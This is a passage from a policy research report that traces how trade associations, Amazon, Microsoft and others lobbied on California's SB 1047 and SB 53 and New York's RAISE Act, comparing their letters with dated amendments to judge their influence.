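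By June the $100 million cost test had replaced the performance test, and a state body could revise the computing figure from 2027. The definition could still change over time in the version the Assembly passed, which the law firm Morgan Lewis summarised in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). In their joint letter of 27 August, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the other signatories objected that the cost test relied on average market prices for cloud computing, while providers often negotiate prices and discounts with each customer. The coalition's broader argument, that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, applied to every version of the bill.

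The bill did create criminal liability, because a developer had to certify its safety determination under penalty of perjury. The coalition argued that nobody could be certain enough to sign. But perjury involves lying, and the coalition did not mention that the March text protected a developer that made a good-faith error, as long as the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

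The caps on civil penalties, 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, at first applied to the whole cost of developing the model except labour. Amendments in April added punitive damages, against the coalition's wishes, but those in August were much more favourable to developers. Wiener removed the perjury penalty, and the final bill applied the percentages only to the cost of the computing power used in training, as the law firm Pillsbury (2024) noted. According to *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, developers would now face civil penalties only if a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could still order a developer to deal with an unreasonable risk before any harm occurred. In September the coalition nevertheless told Newsom that developers would be liable for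 "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs.

The associations deserve some credit for the June changes, since the committee quoted CalChamber when explaining two of them. Their influence on the August changes is less clear, because Anthropic had also asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division, the new state office the coalition disliked. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Wiener relied partly on Anthropic's input. A researcher who finds that an association asked for a change and later got it still needs to check whether others asked for it too.

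### The duties on cloud providers

The rules on computing clusters would have applied even to a hyperscaler that never trained a frontier model of its own.

The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The cloud provider had to record the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and source of payment, including credit card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers. It also had to record the internet address and time of each access. It had to assess, and reassess each year, whether the customer intended to use the cluster to deploy a covered model. The state could demand the records at any time in the next seven years. The provider also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly in an emergency. Wiener told the Senate committee that these "know your customer" rules, similar to those for banks, would help prevent misuse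 by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries.

The coalition first complained that the bill did not specify who "operates" a cluster. It could be the company that owns the machines, the one whose software runs them, or the customer controlling a rented portion. This was a fair point, and the June text did not define the word either. The coalition also objected to collecting customers' personal data and to having to "predict" what they would do. "Predict" is somewhat stronger than the bill's "assess", but a provider would still have had to judge a customer's intentions. It might also have had to question a competitor about its plans, since a company that rents machines from Amazon may be building models that compete with Amazon's.

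The March wording had another flaw, which the coalition did not point out. The duties applied to customers with enough computing power to *train* a covered model, but the provider had to ask whether they meant to *deploy* one. The privacy committee changed "deploy" to "train" in June. It also limited the emergency shutdown to the machines running the customer's models, replaced the yearly checks with a check each time a customer came back for that much computing power, and told providers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

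None of this softened the coalition's language. In March it called the duties "intrusive, if not unreasonable" and focused on how the bill was drafted. In May it warned of "catastrophic implications" for California's technology industry and for American leadership in cloud computing if the state's rules did not match the customer checks that federal agencies were developing. By August it was predicting that customers would leave American cloud providers, and in September it called the requirements "industry-killing".

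The coalition gave no figures for how many customers might leave. Few would have been directly affected, because few buy enough computing power to train a model costing over $100 million. The privacy argument is stronger, since the provider would have kept detailed records on those customers and given those records to the state on request. The August and September letters are poor evidence of what the bill then required, because both quote the provider's duty to assess whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model, wording that the committee had replaced in June.

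The bill would also have required cloud providers to publish a uniform schedule of prices for access to their clusters, with exceptions for public bodies, universities and non-commercial research. None of the coalition's four letters mentions this requirement. Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could use preferential prices to favour some competitors over others. Since hyperscalers often negotiate discounts, a uniform price list could have threatened them more than keeping records on a few very large customers. The price rule was still in the bill in June. The coalition may have omitted it because associations have members who buy cloud services as well as members who sell them.

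The three hyperscalers had an obvious interest in the coalition's objections to the cluster duties, but that does not show that they wrote or requested those objections. The companies' published lists also do not prove that any of them belonged to CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA or SIIA in 2024. Microsoft paid the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the year to June 2024, but that group's letter to Newsom was about open-source models, small businesses and the duplication of federal work, and did not mention the cluster duties.

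### What Microsoft and Amazon did in their own names

Microsoft lobbied directly on SB 1047. The Markup reports that three companies, Microsoft, Meta and Google, sent lengthy letters to legislators. The article quotes Meta's warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and Google's warning that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. It does not quote Microsoft or describe what the company asked for.

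The article mentions Microsoft's letter in a sentence about how vocal the technology giants had been in opposing the bill, which suggests but does not establish that Microsoft opposed it too. Microsoft may have opposed the whole bill, offered to accept it with amendments, or commented on particular clauses such as the cluster duties. Only the letter can settle this, and a copy could be requested from Wiener's office or the committees that heard the bill. Until then, it is accurate to write that Microsoft sent legislators a letter about SB 1047, but not that it demanded the same changes as TechNet.

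The bill analyses do not give a full record of company letters. All nine opponents on the Senate committee's list in April were associations. The Assembly committee's longer list in June does not include Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Meta in any category, although Meta wrote to Wiener that month.

There is less evidence about Amazon, whose direct position on the bill is unknown. It is not on either list, and The Markup does not mention a letter from it, but that does not show that it was silent. The next step is to check whether Amazon's quarterly California lobbying reports for January to September 2024 list SB 1047, though a listing would show only that Amazon lobbied on the bill, not its position.

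A company's investments are not reliable evidence of its position on the bill. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, which gave the bill cautious support after the August amendments, but this does not show that Amazon supported it too. ThePrint reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also invested in Anthropic, and that Google had criticised the bill in its own letter. Similarly, OpenAI's opposition does not establish Microsoft's position, even though Microsoft was its largest backer. Critics of the bill also spoke at a town hall at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but Wiener took part in the same event, so it does not show Microsoft's position either.

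### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He noted at the start of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill would regulate both developers and "those providing the computing power", so he was aware of the cluster duties. But he mainly objected to regulating models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

In March, the coalition had made two very similar arguments, that size was a poor measure of risk and that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Newsom did accept the need for safety protocols, although Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and their co-signatories had called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical".

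The similarity is weak evidence that the coalition persuaded Newsom, because CalChamber had used his own arguments. At a conference in Berkeley in May, months before the veto requests, he had warned against over-regulating AI and chasing "a shiny object", and CalChamber quoted those words back to him in its September letter. CalChamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked Newsom for the veto in a statement on its website (CalChamber, 2024), but any opponent of the bill might have done the same.

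Many others opposed the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that it would hinder innovation and weaken the country's lead in technology. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it, circulated by the start-up incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI wrote in opposition later in August, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Office of Senator Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also opposed it.

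Members of Congress from Newsom's party may have mattered more. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024, noting that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills. Eight members of California's delegation then wrote to Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The law firm Covington & Burling, in *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), described such public appeals as rare. The associations evidently thought the Democrats' views would carry weight with Newsom, since CalChamber quoted Pelosi, the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren, and the groups behind the joint letter quoted the eight members.

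On this record, the associations asked for a veto, Newsom vetoed the bill, and his main reason resembled two of theirs. That is not enough evidence to say that the associations caused the veto, and there is even less evidence that Amazon or Microsoft did.

The coalition also offered Newsom an alternative, writing in September that it would support "something similar" to the White House's voluntary commitments through an executive order or a bill the following year. In CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that February, the group said more specifically that it would support "reasonable safety frameworks" that required certain best practices, as long as they did not regulate the models themselves. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would test whether the group would support such a framework in practice.

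## California's SB 53: matching requests to amendments

CalChamber never supported SB 53, even though it had written in February 2025 that it could accept a law requiring safety frameworks. Along with CCIA and TechNet, it registered as "oppose unless amended" in July and still held that position in September. In between, the legislature rewrote much of the bill, and some of the new wording closely follows the three groups' requests. SB 53 is a good bill for tracing an association's influence because committee staff reprinted long extracts from the groups' letters and then listed the changes.

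### Who opposed the bill

For the hearing on 11 September, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded these positions:

- Opposed: BSA, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation.
- Oppose unless amended: CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers.
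- Support: Anthropic, together with unions, AI safety groups and many other organisations.

No AI developer is on the opposition list, and Anthropic is the only frontier model developer on the support list. To learn what the other large developers thought, readers have to rely on trade associations' letters or look for evidence elsewhere.

In July, only Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, according to the earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. BSA and CTA joined them after 16 July, when the committee added a requirement for outside audits, and both groups attacked the audits in their letters. The legislature then removed the requirement, but neither group had changed its registered position by 11 September. None of the analyses reprints a letter from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, so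 its reasons are unknown.

The Senate's list is less reliable. An analysis from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), dated 12 September, lists CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet under "Opposition" without mentioning that they had offered to drop their opposition in return for amendments. It leaves Chamber of Progress off the list but reprints that group's letter as the only argument against the bill. Anthropic is missing from the supporters, perhaps because staff had verified the list on 9 September. The Senate's list does give BSA's correct name, so BSA was almost certainly the "Business Software Association" on the Assembly's list.

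### Dating each letter to a version

SB 53 changed so much in 2025 that a fair complaint in one month could be wrong in the next.

- Until July, the bill protected whistleblowers and planned the public computing cluster CalCompute, but did not require safety frameworks. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no opposition to this version in April.
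- On 8 July, Wiener added safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models and incident reports. The bill now applied to developers that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, whatever that had cost. It left the size of the penalties blank.
- On 17 July, the privacy committee's amendments went into print. They added yearly audits from 2030, penalties of up to $10 million and a second test for coverage, annual revenue of over $100 million.
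- On 2 September, after the Assembly's appropriations committee had voted on the bill, a new version appeared without the audits. The revenue test had risen to $500 million.
- On 5 September, a further rewrite made most of the remaining changes.

CalChamber's coalition wrote on 12 July about the 8 July version of the bill, and again in September about the 5 September version. CTA wrote on 12 August and BSA on 21 August, when the bill still included the audits.

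Chamber of Progress's letter is the hardest to match to a version of the bill. The group criticized "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in the spring version. But its letter also discusses the term "catastrophic risk" and cites section numbers from the July rewrite, which had no cost test, so the complaint was already out of date when the committee first printed it in July. The group also objected to the phrase "materially likely", which is not in the definition of catastrophic risk that the committee reprinted.

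Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included this letter in their floor analyses of 2 and 5 September, and it appears again in the Senate's analysis of 12 September. Chamber of Progress had not studied the final text, and the final text contained no cost test, but someone who read only the Senate's analysis might reasonably conclude otherwise on both points. Consumer Technology Association (2025) made a similar mistake in August, when it told Newsom that the bill measured computing power by its cost.

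Staff-written parts of a bill analysis can also contain outdated wording. According to the summary in the 2 September floor analysis, SB 53 requires operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. SB 1047 contained that requirement, but SB 53 contains nothing similar. The error matters for research on Amazon and Microsoft because it suggests that SB 53 could have hurt their cloud businesses, as SB 1047 could have. Such claims can be checked reliably only against the text of the bill.

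### What the associations argued

In its letter of 21 August, the Business Software Alliance objected mainly that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses, that it was too prescriptive, that its definitions of risk were vague, that audits were premature and that the rules on reporting incidents were unworkable. It also warned that publishing safety frameworks could help attackers.

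The charge that the bill was prescriptive is only partly fair. The July version required developers to cover ten topics "in specific detail", including their tests and cybersecurity practices. But it set no standards for tests, risk thresholds or safeguards, and let each developer choose its own.

BSA had a better case on incident reports. The July version counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, so a developer would have had to report to the state even when, in BSA's example, an employee gained access through a clerical error and changed nothing. BSA also asked whether the 15-day deadline started when a company first suspected an incident or when it confirmed one. The bill's only wording on this was that the deadline started on "discovering" the incident, and the September version kept it.

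BSA argued that there were few standards for auditing AI systems and that auditors would need access to confidential information. Both points were reasonable in 2025, and the committee had acknowledged the shortage of qualified auditors by delaying the audit requirement until 2030. Some of BSA's other points were weaker. It doubted that auditors could vouch for an AI system's performance, but the bill required them only to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. BSA also complained that the summary sent to the Attorney General had no protection for trade secrets. The July amendments exempted those summaries from California's public records law and barred the Attorney General from including trade secrets in the yearly public report.

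CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took a friendlier tone in September, thanking Wiener for "meaningful improvements". Their first complaint was that SB 53 depended on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They quoted the governor's expert group, which had cautioned against such thresholds because small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. This was their best argument, since Newsom had set up the group himself. But they overstated it by writing that the bill covered models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Under the September text, a smaller company that trained a frontier model still had to publish a short report on it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

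The bill required large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they used internally. The three groups objected that doing so every three months was unnecessary, but again left out a relevant provision, which let a developer propose another reasonable schedule. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. The bill already required the state's Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with a specific need for them, though that could not guarantee the summaries would stay secure.

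The associations also contradicted each other. CalChamber's coalition complained that SB 53 exempted smaller developers, while Chamber of Progress complained that it burdened start-ups. Chamber of Progress made the first complaint too, arguing that the supposed cost test might miss small but dangerous models. The complaint about start-ups was weak once the committee added a revenue test, and few start-ups could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations anyway.

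Amazon and Google fund all four of these groups, but the groups' letters conflict on whether small developers should have more duties or fewer, so the letters can't all represent both companies' views. CalChamber's coalition acknowledged such differences in its July letter, which includes a section whose heading refers to "areas of competing viewpoints in industry". That section covers incident reports, confidentiality, and how to divide responsibility between a model's original developer and those who modify it.

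### Comparing the requests with the text

It is easy to find an association that asked for a change and got it. To judge whether the association made a difference, a researcher can go through the following steps:

1. Identify the version of the bill that each letter discusses, and list every request in the letter.
2. Compare that version with later ones, and note which requests succeeded, partly succeeded or failed.
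3. Give more weight to a specific phrase or mechanism that turns up in the bill than to a general wish, such as lower penalties, that almost any opponent would share.
4. Find out who else asked for the same change, and whether the bill's author had other reasons to make it.
5. List the changes that no letter requested. Together with the failed requests, they guard against counting only an association's successes.

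The September analysis of SB 53 lists 13 ways in which the legislature had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". The table below compares the main changes with the letters and adds some requests that failed.

| Request | Text of 17 July | Text of 5 September | Remaining complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside audits (BSA, CTA) | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits | None on record |
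| Cover models by risk, not by the developer's size (CalChamber's coalition) | Only developers with revenue over $100 million | Fullest duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | The bill still overlooks small developers of risky models |
| Clearer definitions of risk, with exclusions (CalChamber's coalition; BSA also called them vague) | Separate definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" | One definition, with several exclusions | Whistleblowers and companies may still read the terms differently |
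| No power for the Attorney General to change who is covered (CalChamber's coalition) | Attorney General could redefine "large developer" | Department of Technology advises the legislature each year | None in the September letter |
| Less detailed disclosure, using existing model cards (CalChamber's coalition) | Frameworks "in specific detail"; separate report for each new model | More general descriptions; model cards acceptable if they contain the required information | Developers must still justify what they redact |
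| More protection for sensitive information (CalChamber's coalition, BSA) | Developers publish risk assessments of internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Too frequent; the state may not keep them secure |
| Do not define contractors as employees (CalChamber's coalition) | Whistleblower protection for employees and contractors | Protection only for certain employees | The industry doesn't need its own whistleblower law |
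| Lighter penalties, aimed at serious failures (CalChamber's coalition) | Four caps, from $10,000 to $10 million | One cap of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity | Too high for paperwork errors |
| 60 days to correct a violation (CalChamber's coalition) | 30 days for a first minor violation | No such period | Same request |
| More time to investigate incidents (CalChamber's coalition, BSA) | 15 days to report | 15 days, but developers can amend a report later | Same request |
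| No responsibility for models that others have modified (CalChamber's coalition) | No clear exemption | No clear exemption | Same request |

The strongest evidence of influence is in the definition of catastrophic risk. In July, CalChamber's coalition asked for the safety frameworks to leave out six things: blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution", cyber threats and "federation operation", which is probably a misprint for federal operations. The September version excluded three of them, which is unlikely to be a coincidence given how specific the list was. The definition no longer covered risks from information that was already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, or harm to which the model had not materially contributed. Extortion, theft and cyberattacks stayed in, but only where the model acted without meaningful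 human oversight.

The change to the Attorney General's powers is nearly as convincing a match. The coalition had argued that decisions about who the law covers belonged to the legislature, and suggested a yearly review by a legislative committee. The September version gave the yearly review to the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations to the legislature.

Two of the bill's changes went further than the letters had asked. The coalition did not want the bill to define contractors as employees, because it feared confusion about their legal status, but it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would protect both groups. The September version instead dropped contractors, which left outside testers and auditors without the bill's protection. Either someone asked for this privately or Wiener decided on it for another reason.

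The narrower definition of a critical safety incident also excluded much more than the clerical error in BSA's example. Under the September version, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights under that heading if nobody was hurt.

The higher revenue threshold is the poorest match. None of the letters that staff reprinted contains a request for $500 million, and CalChamber's coalition wanted the legislature to stop using developers' size altogether. The staff nevertheless listed the increase among the changes made for the opposition. The 5 September version also widened the bill by giving some duties to frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue, which the July version had not covered. The staff's list also includes a ban on cities and counties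 making their own rules for frontier developers, though none of the reprinted letters contains a request for one.

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million helped only the worst repeat offenders. The July version capped the penalty at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and at $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous. For one that was both, the cap was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The September version replaced all four caps with a single cap of $1 million. The penalty must still reflect the severity of the violation, so a late document is very unlikely to bring a $1 million penalty. Even so, the maximum for a paperwork error had risen a hundredfold, and the coalition had reason to complain about it.

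Developers also lost the 30 days that the July version had given them to correct a first minor violation. The coalition had asked for 60 days, so the loss is good evidence that the associations could not get whatever they wanted.

How much the associations gained also depends on where the comparison starts. The staff's list starts from the July amendments, when SB 53 was at its strictest. Wiener's text of 8 July had contained no audits, so the associations' success on audits was to reverse an amendment less than seven weeks old. The final law is much stronger than the version that passed the Senate in May, which had no safety frameworks or incident reports.

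### Other explanations for the changes

The staff's phrase "to address opposition concerns" is strong evidence, because the committee's consultant had followed the bill since at least July. But the staff applied it to 13 changes without saying which opponent wanted which. The phrase also does not rule out several other influences.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the most obvious other explanation for SB 53's modesty. Wiener knew the governor could veto a second bill, so he had a reason to keep it modest even if no association had written to him. The timing supports this. By April 2025, before anyone had registered opposition to SB 53, he had already left out SB 1047's most disputed parts, including the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duties on cloud providers. Lobbying on SB 53 cannot explain those omissions, although lobbying on SB 1047 might.

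The report by the governor's expert group explains the bill's growth better than its later narrowing. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave Wiener the go-ahead to add transparency rules in July. The group had also stressed independent evaluation, and staff relied on its report when they proposed the audits. Removing the audits therefore went against the experts' advice, as did keeping a threshold based on revenue. The experts had recommended concentrating on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The coalition quoted this recommendation, so Wiener could have taken the idea of excluding public information from either source.

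OpenAI lobbied in its own name. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The September version has a slightly similar provision, which lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that can stand in for the state's if they are at least as strict. That version does not mention the European code or voluntary agreements, so OpenAI got at most part of what it asked for.

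Anthropic's support may also have been a reason to narrow the bill. The company was not listed as a supporter in July. In its letter in the September analysis, Anthropic mentioned confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which were new in the 5 September version, so it was probably writing about that version. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had criticised. The higher revenue threshold therefore fits Anthropic's stated views better than TechNet's, even though Anthropic had joined TechNet by October 2024. The letter does not show whether Anthropic asked for any of the changes.

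Cost could also have influenced the amendments. The Department of Justice told the appropriations committee that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to handle incident reports and enforcement, and could not absorb the cost. The 5 September version moved incident reports from the Attorney General, who heads that department, to the Office of Emergency Services. Nothing in the record shows that cost was the reason, but the associations did not ask for the move in their letters.

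CTA objected to the bill's audits on 12 August and BSA on 21 August, the day after the bill went onto the appropriations committee's suspense file. The committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the next version no longer included the audits. Industry opposition likely contributed, since the change followed a specific request and went against the expert group's advice. But the record does not show who persuaded the committee. Much of the lobbying took place privately in Wiener's office, according to Transformer, and CTA itself acknowledged "meaningful engagement with industry" by the bill's sponsor.

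CTA had asked Newsom to veto SB 53 if it reached him in its August form. The bill had changed by the time it reached him, and he signed it. In his signing statement he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener had evidently judged correctly what the governor would accept, and the associations' pressure may have helped him do so.

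### What the companies did in their own names

None of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta appears on the Senate Judiciary Committee's April list, the Assembly committee's July and September lists, or the Senate floor list. The public record of SB 53 contains no letter from any of them, though Microsoft, Google and Meta had all written to legislators about SB 1047.

The documents mention some of the companies, but only in letters written by others. In its letter, Anthropic credits Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety practices like its own. In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted in April, the bill's sponsors named Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that already had internal processes for employees to raise concerns. These statements suggest that Microsoft could have complied with parts of SB 53 without much difficulty, but they do not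 show that it supported the bill. Neither letter mentions Amazon.

In August 2025, Meta launched a political action committee called Meta California, which Transformer describes as aiming to discourage AI regulation. Such committees spend money on elections, so this is evidence of Meta's general attitude to state AI laws, not of a position on SB 53.

The companies may still have lobbied on the bill privately. Transformer reports that the industry complained about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws, but does not say which companies complained. Amazon's and Microsoft's California lobbying reports for July to September 2025 are the next records to check, because that quarter covers every important change from the July rewrite to the governor's signature. Wiener's office and the two Assembly committees might also release any letters that staff did not reprint.

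The evidence so far indicates that the legislature narrowed SB 53 partly in response to opposition. Several amendments closely follow requests from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, all of which Amazon funds. BSA, which named Microsoft as a member, opposed the bill and asked legislators not to require audits. The evidence does not show that Amazon or Microsoft had the audits removed. Even the indirect link to Amazon is weak, because the two associations whose letters object to the audits are BSA, which is not on Amazon's list of payments, and CTA, whose letter does not name its members.

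## New York's RAISE Act: following a bill to the governor's desk

Committee staff in California recorded changes to SB 53 as they happened, but New York's most important changes to RAISE came after the legislature had voted. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it did not reach Governor Hochul until December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Hochul and the legislature settled the final terms in the two weeks before she signed it on 19 December.

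New York's governors negotiate chapter amendments in private, as San Francisco Public Press pointed out, and the public learned of Hochul's proposal only because people showed it to reporters. Up to June, researchers can compare letters with dated versions of the bill. After that, they have to rely on veto requests, leaks, the governor's signing memorandum and the text of the amendment. They can also request the "bill jacket", the file New York keeps on each bill a governor signs or vetoes, which often contains letters from companies and associations.

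### The letters to the legislature

The main letter of opposition, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), is dated 12 May. Five of the eight main trade associations signed it: Chamber of Progress, SIIA, BSA, CCIA and NetChoice. The other signatories were Engine, which speaks for start-ups, the R Street Institute, TechFreedom, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed in a personal capacity. Amazon lists payments to four of the five associations for 2025, and BSA named Microsoft as a member three months after the letter, so both companies are indirectly linked to the letter.

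The letter's details match the bill as introduced in March, which is on the New York State Senate's website. The letter's most alarming claim was that developers might need "affirmative approval" before releasing or significantly updating a model, but the bill did not require approval. Before release, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and send the attorney general a copy, but it did not have to wait for an answer. The developer decided for itself whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could later ask a court for a penalty or for an order that might have stopped a release, but this power was much weaker than a licensing system. The signatories also described the yearly audits as part of a "pre-deployment" regime, although a developer could have released models between audits.

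They argued that the bill would fall hardest on "upstart model developers", and pointed to New York's 2,000 AI start-ups. But very few start-ups could afford the $100 million in training costs that brought a company under the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names one possible exception, Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models without any revenue. Jack Clark of Anthropic also considered the bill a risk to smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

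A better argument is that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly, by discouraging large developers from publishing the weights of open models for anyone to use. Many start-ups build on these models. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) made this argument in June, as did the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities.

The letter's signatories were right that the March bill tied fines to computing costs. It capped them at 5% of what the developer had spent on training frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. But the signatories also complained that fines depended on "personnel headcount", which misread a penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the employee, for each employee whom a company punished for raising safety concerns.

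Their complaint about misuse by third parties had more substance. Under the March text, harm that someone else inflicted could count against a developer if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely", which is a loose test for a general-purpose tool. But the bill penalised developers for failing in their own duties, such as having appropriate safeguards, rather than for every misuse of a model.

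By the time the bill passed, the legislature had changed much of what the signatories disliked. The New York State Senate's final print did not require audits or impose per-employee fines. It applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which addressed a complaint that the bill would regulate developers with no ties to the state. It also tightened the rule on harm involving third parties. Such harm could now be attributed to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

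Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes NetChoice and others as lobbying the legislature unsuccessfully. They failed to stop the bill, but several of the changes to it closely follow the May letter. Nothing public shows who obtained those changes.

One change helped the largest developers but not the upstarts that the letter's signatories said they were worried about. The legislature replaced the percentage fines with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, which were lower only for developers that had spent more than $200 million on training. A company whose training spending had just passed $100 million would have faced a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation instead of $5 million.

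### Letters that were out of date

Three groups sent further or separate letters in June, as the bill was changing. CCIA (2025) sent its own on 3 June, repeating the complaint about third parties and adding that the bill would void contract terms that shift liability to users. Open-source licences normally contain such terms, and CCIA argued that developers could not function without them. The March text did ban such terms, but only where they shifted liability for violating RAISE itself, so a developer could still have disclaimed responsibility for other harms.

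The final version of the bill dropped the ban. CCIA (2025) still warned, in calling for a veto on 17 June, that the bill would eliminate legal protections that developers relied on. This objection had already been overstated on 3 June, and with the ban gone it was wrong.

The Consumer Technology Association wrote its 9 June memorandum about an intermediate version of the bill that still required audits. The association objected that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. Three days later the legislature passed the bill without the audit requirement, so the memorandum is not evidence that the association objected to the version Hochul received.

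The AI Alliance (2025) wrote on 10 June that the bill would act as a "de facto ban" on large open models. The text did not ban them, but the concern was reasonable, since a developer that could not control its published weights might decide not to publish any. The Alliance's other main argument was that computing power is a poor measure of risk because small models keep improving. Here the Alliance ignored that RAISE also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final print included such models if they cost more than $5 million in computing power to produce.

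TechNet had joined the California coalitions against SB 1047 and SB 53, but it did not sign the May letter and does not seem to have published a position on RAISE. It may have lobbied in private or left New York to other groups. Its California letters are not enough to establish its position on RAISE.

San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported the bill. The count is a poor measure of influence, since one letter from five associations can carry more weight than dozens from individuals.

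### The requests for a veto

On 17 June, five days after the vote, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025) wrote the association's letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, based on the version that had passed. Most of the letter concerned vagueness. Hedger complained that developers would have to judge what counted as an "unreasonable risk" or a "reasonable" protection, and would face large fines if a court disagreed. This described the bill fairly, though courts apply standards of reasonableness in many other areas of law. Hedger also treated "reasonably foreseeable" misuse as a burden on developers, although the legislature had used that phrase to limit their responsibility.

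NetChoice also made a broader constitutional argument, that requiring a company to describe how it would reduce the risk of critical harm was compelled speech. It relied on a 2024 ruling it had won against California in the federal appeals court for the western states, which does not bind courts in New York. If the argument is right, it also applies to California's SB 53 and the final version of RAISE, because both require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Copying California's law therefore could not have satisfied NetChoice's objection.

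Chamber of Progress also wanted a veto. It predicted that RAISE would be an "eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups and called the bill rushed, although Transformer had first reported on it in January.

Tech:NYC took a softer line in a statement on 18 June, warning that RAISE and several other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI" if they became law, but not explicitly asking for a veto (Tech:NYC, 2025). The group said the bills would burden start-ups and smaller companies and keep industries such as finance, advertising and medicine from adopting AI. It did not say which complaint applied to which bill. The complaint about adoption is hard to connect with RAISE, whose duties fell on companies that train frontier models, not on businesses that use them.

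### What the companies did

The best evidence of direct lobbying concerns Google and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE. Its companion report, *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), drew on filings with the state's ethics and lobbying commission and found that a handful of large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023, and that Anthropic had first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025.

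New York filings do not break down a lobbyist's fees by bill, so there is no reliable figure for what any of these companies spent on RAISE alone.

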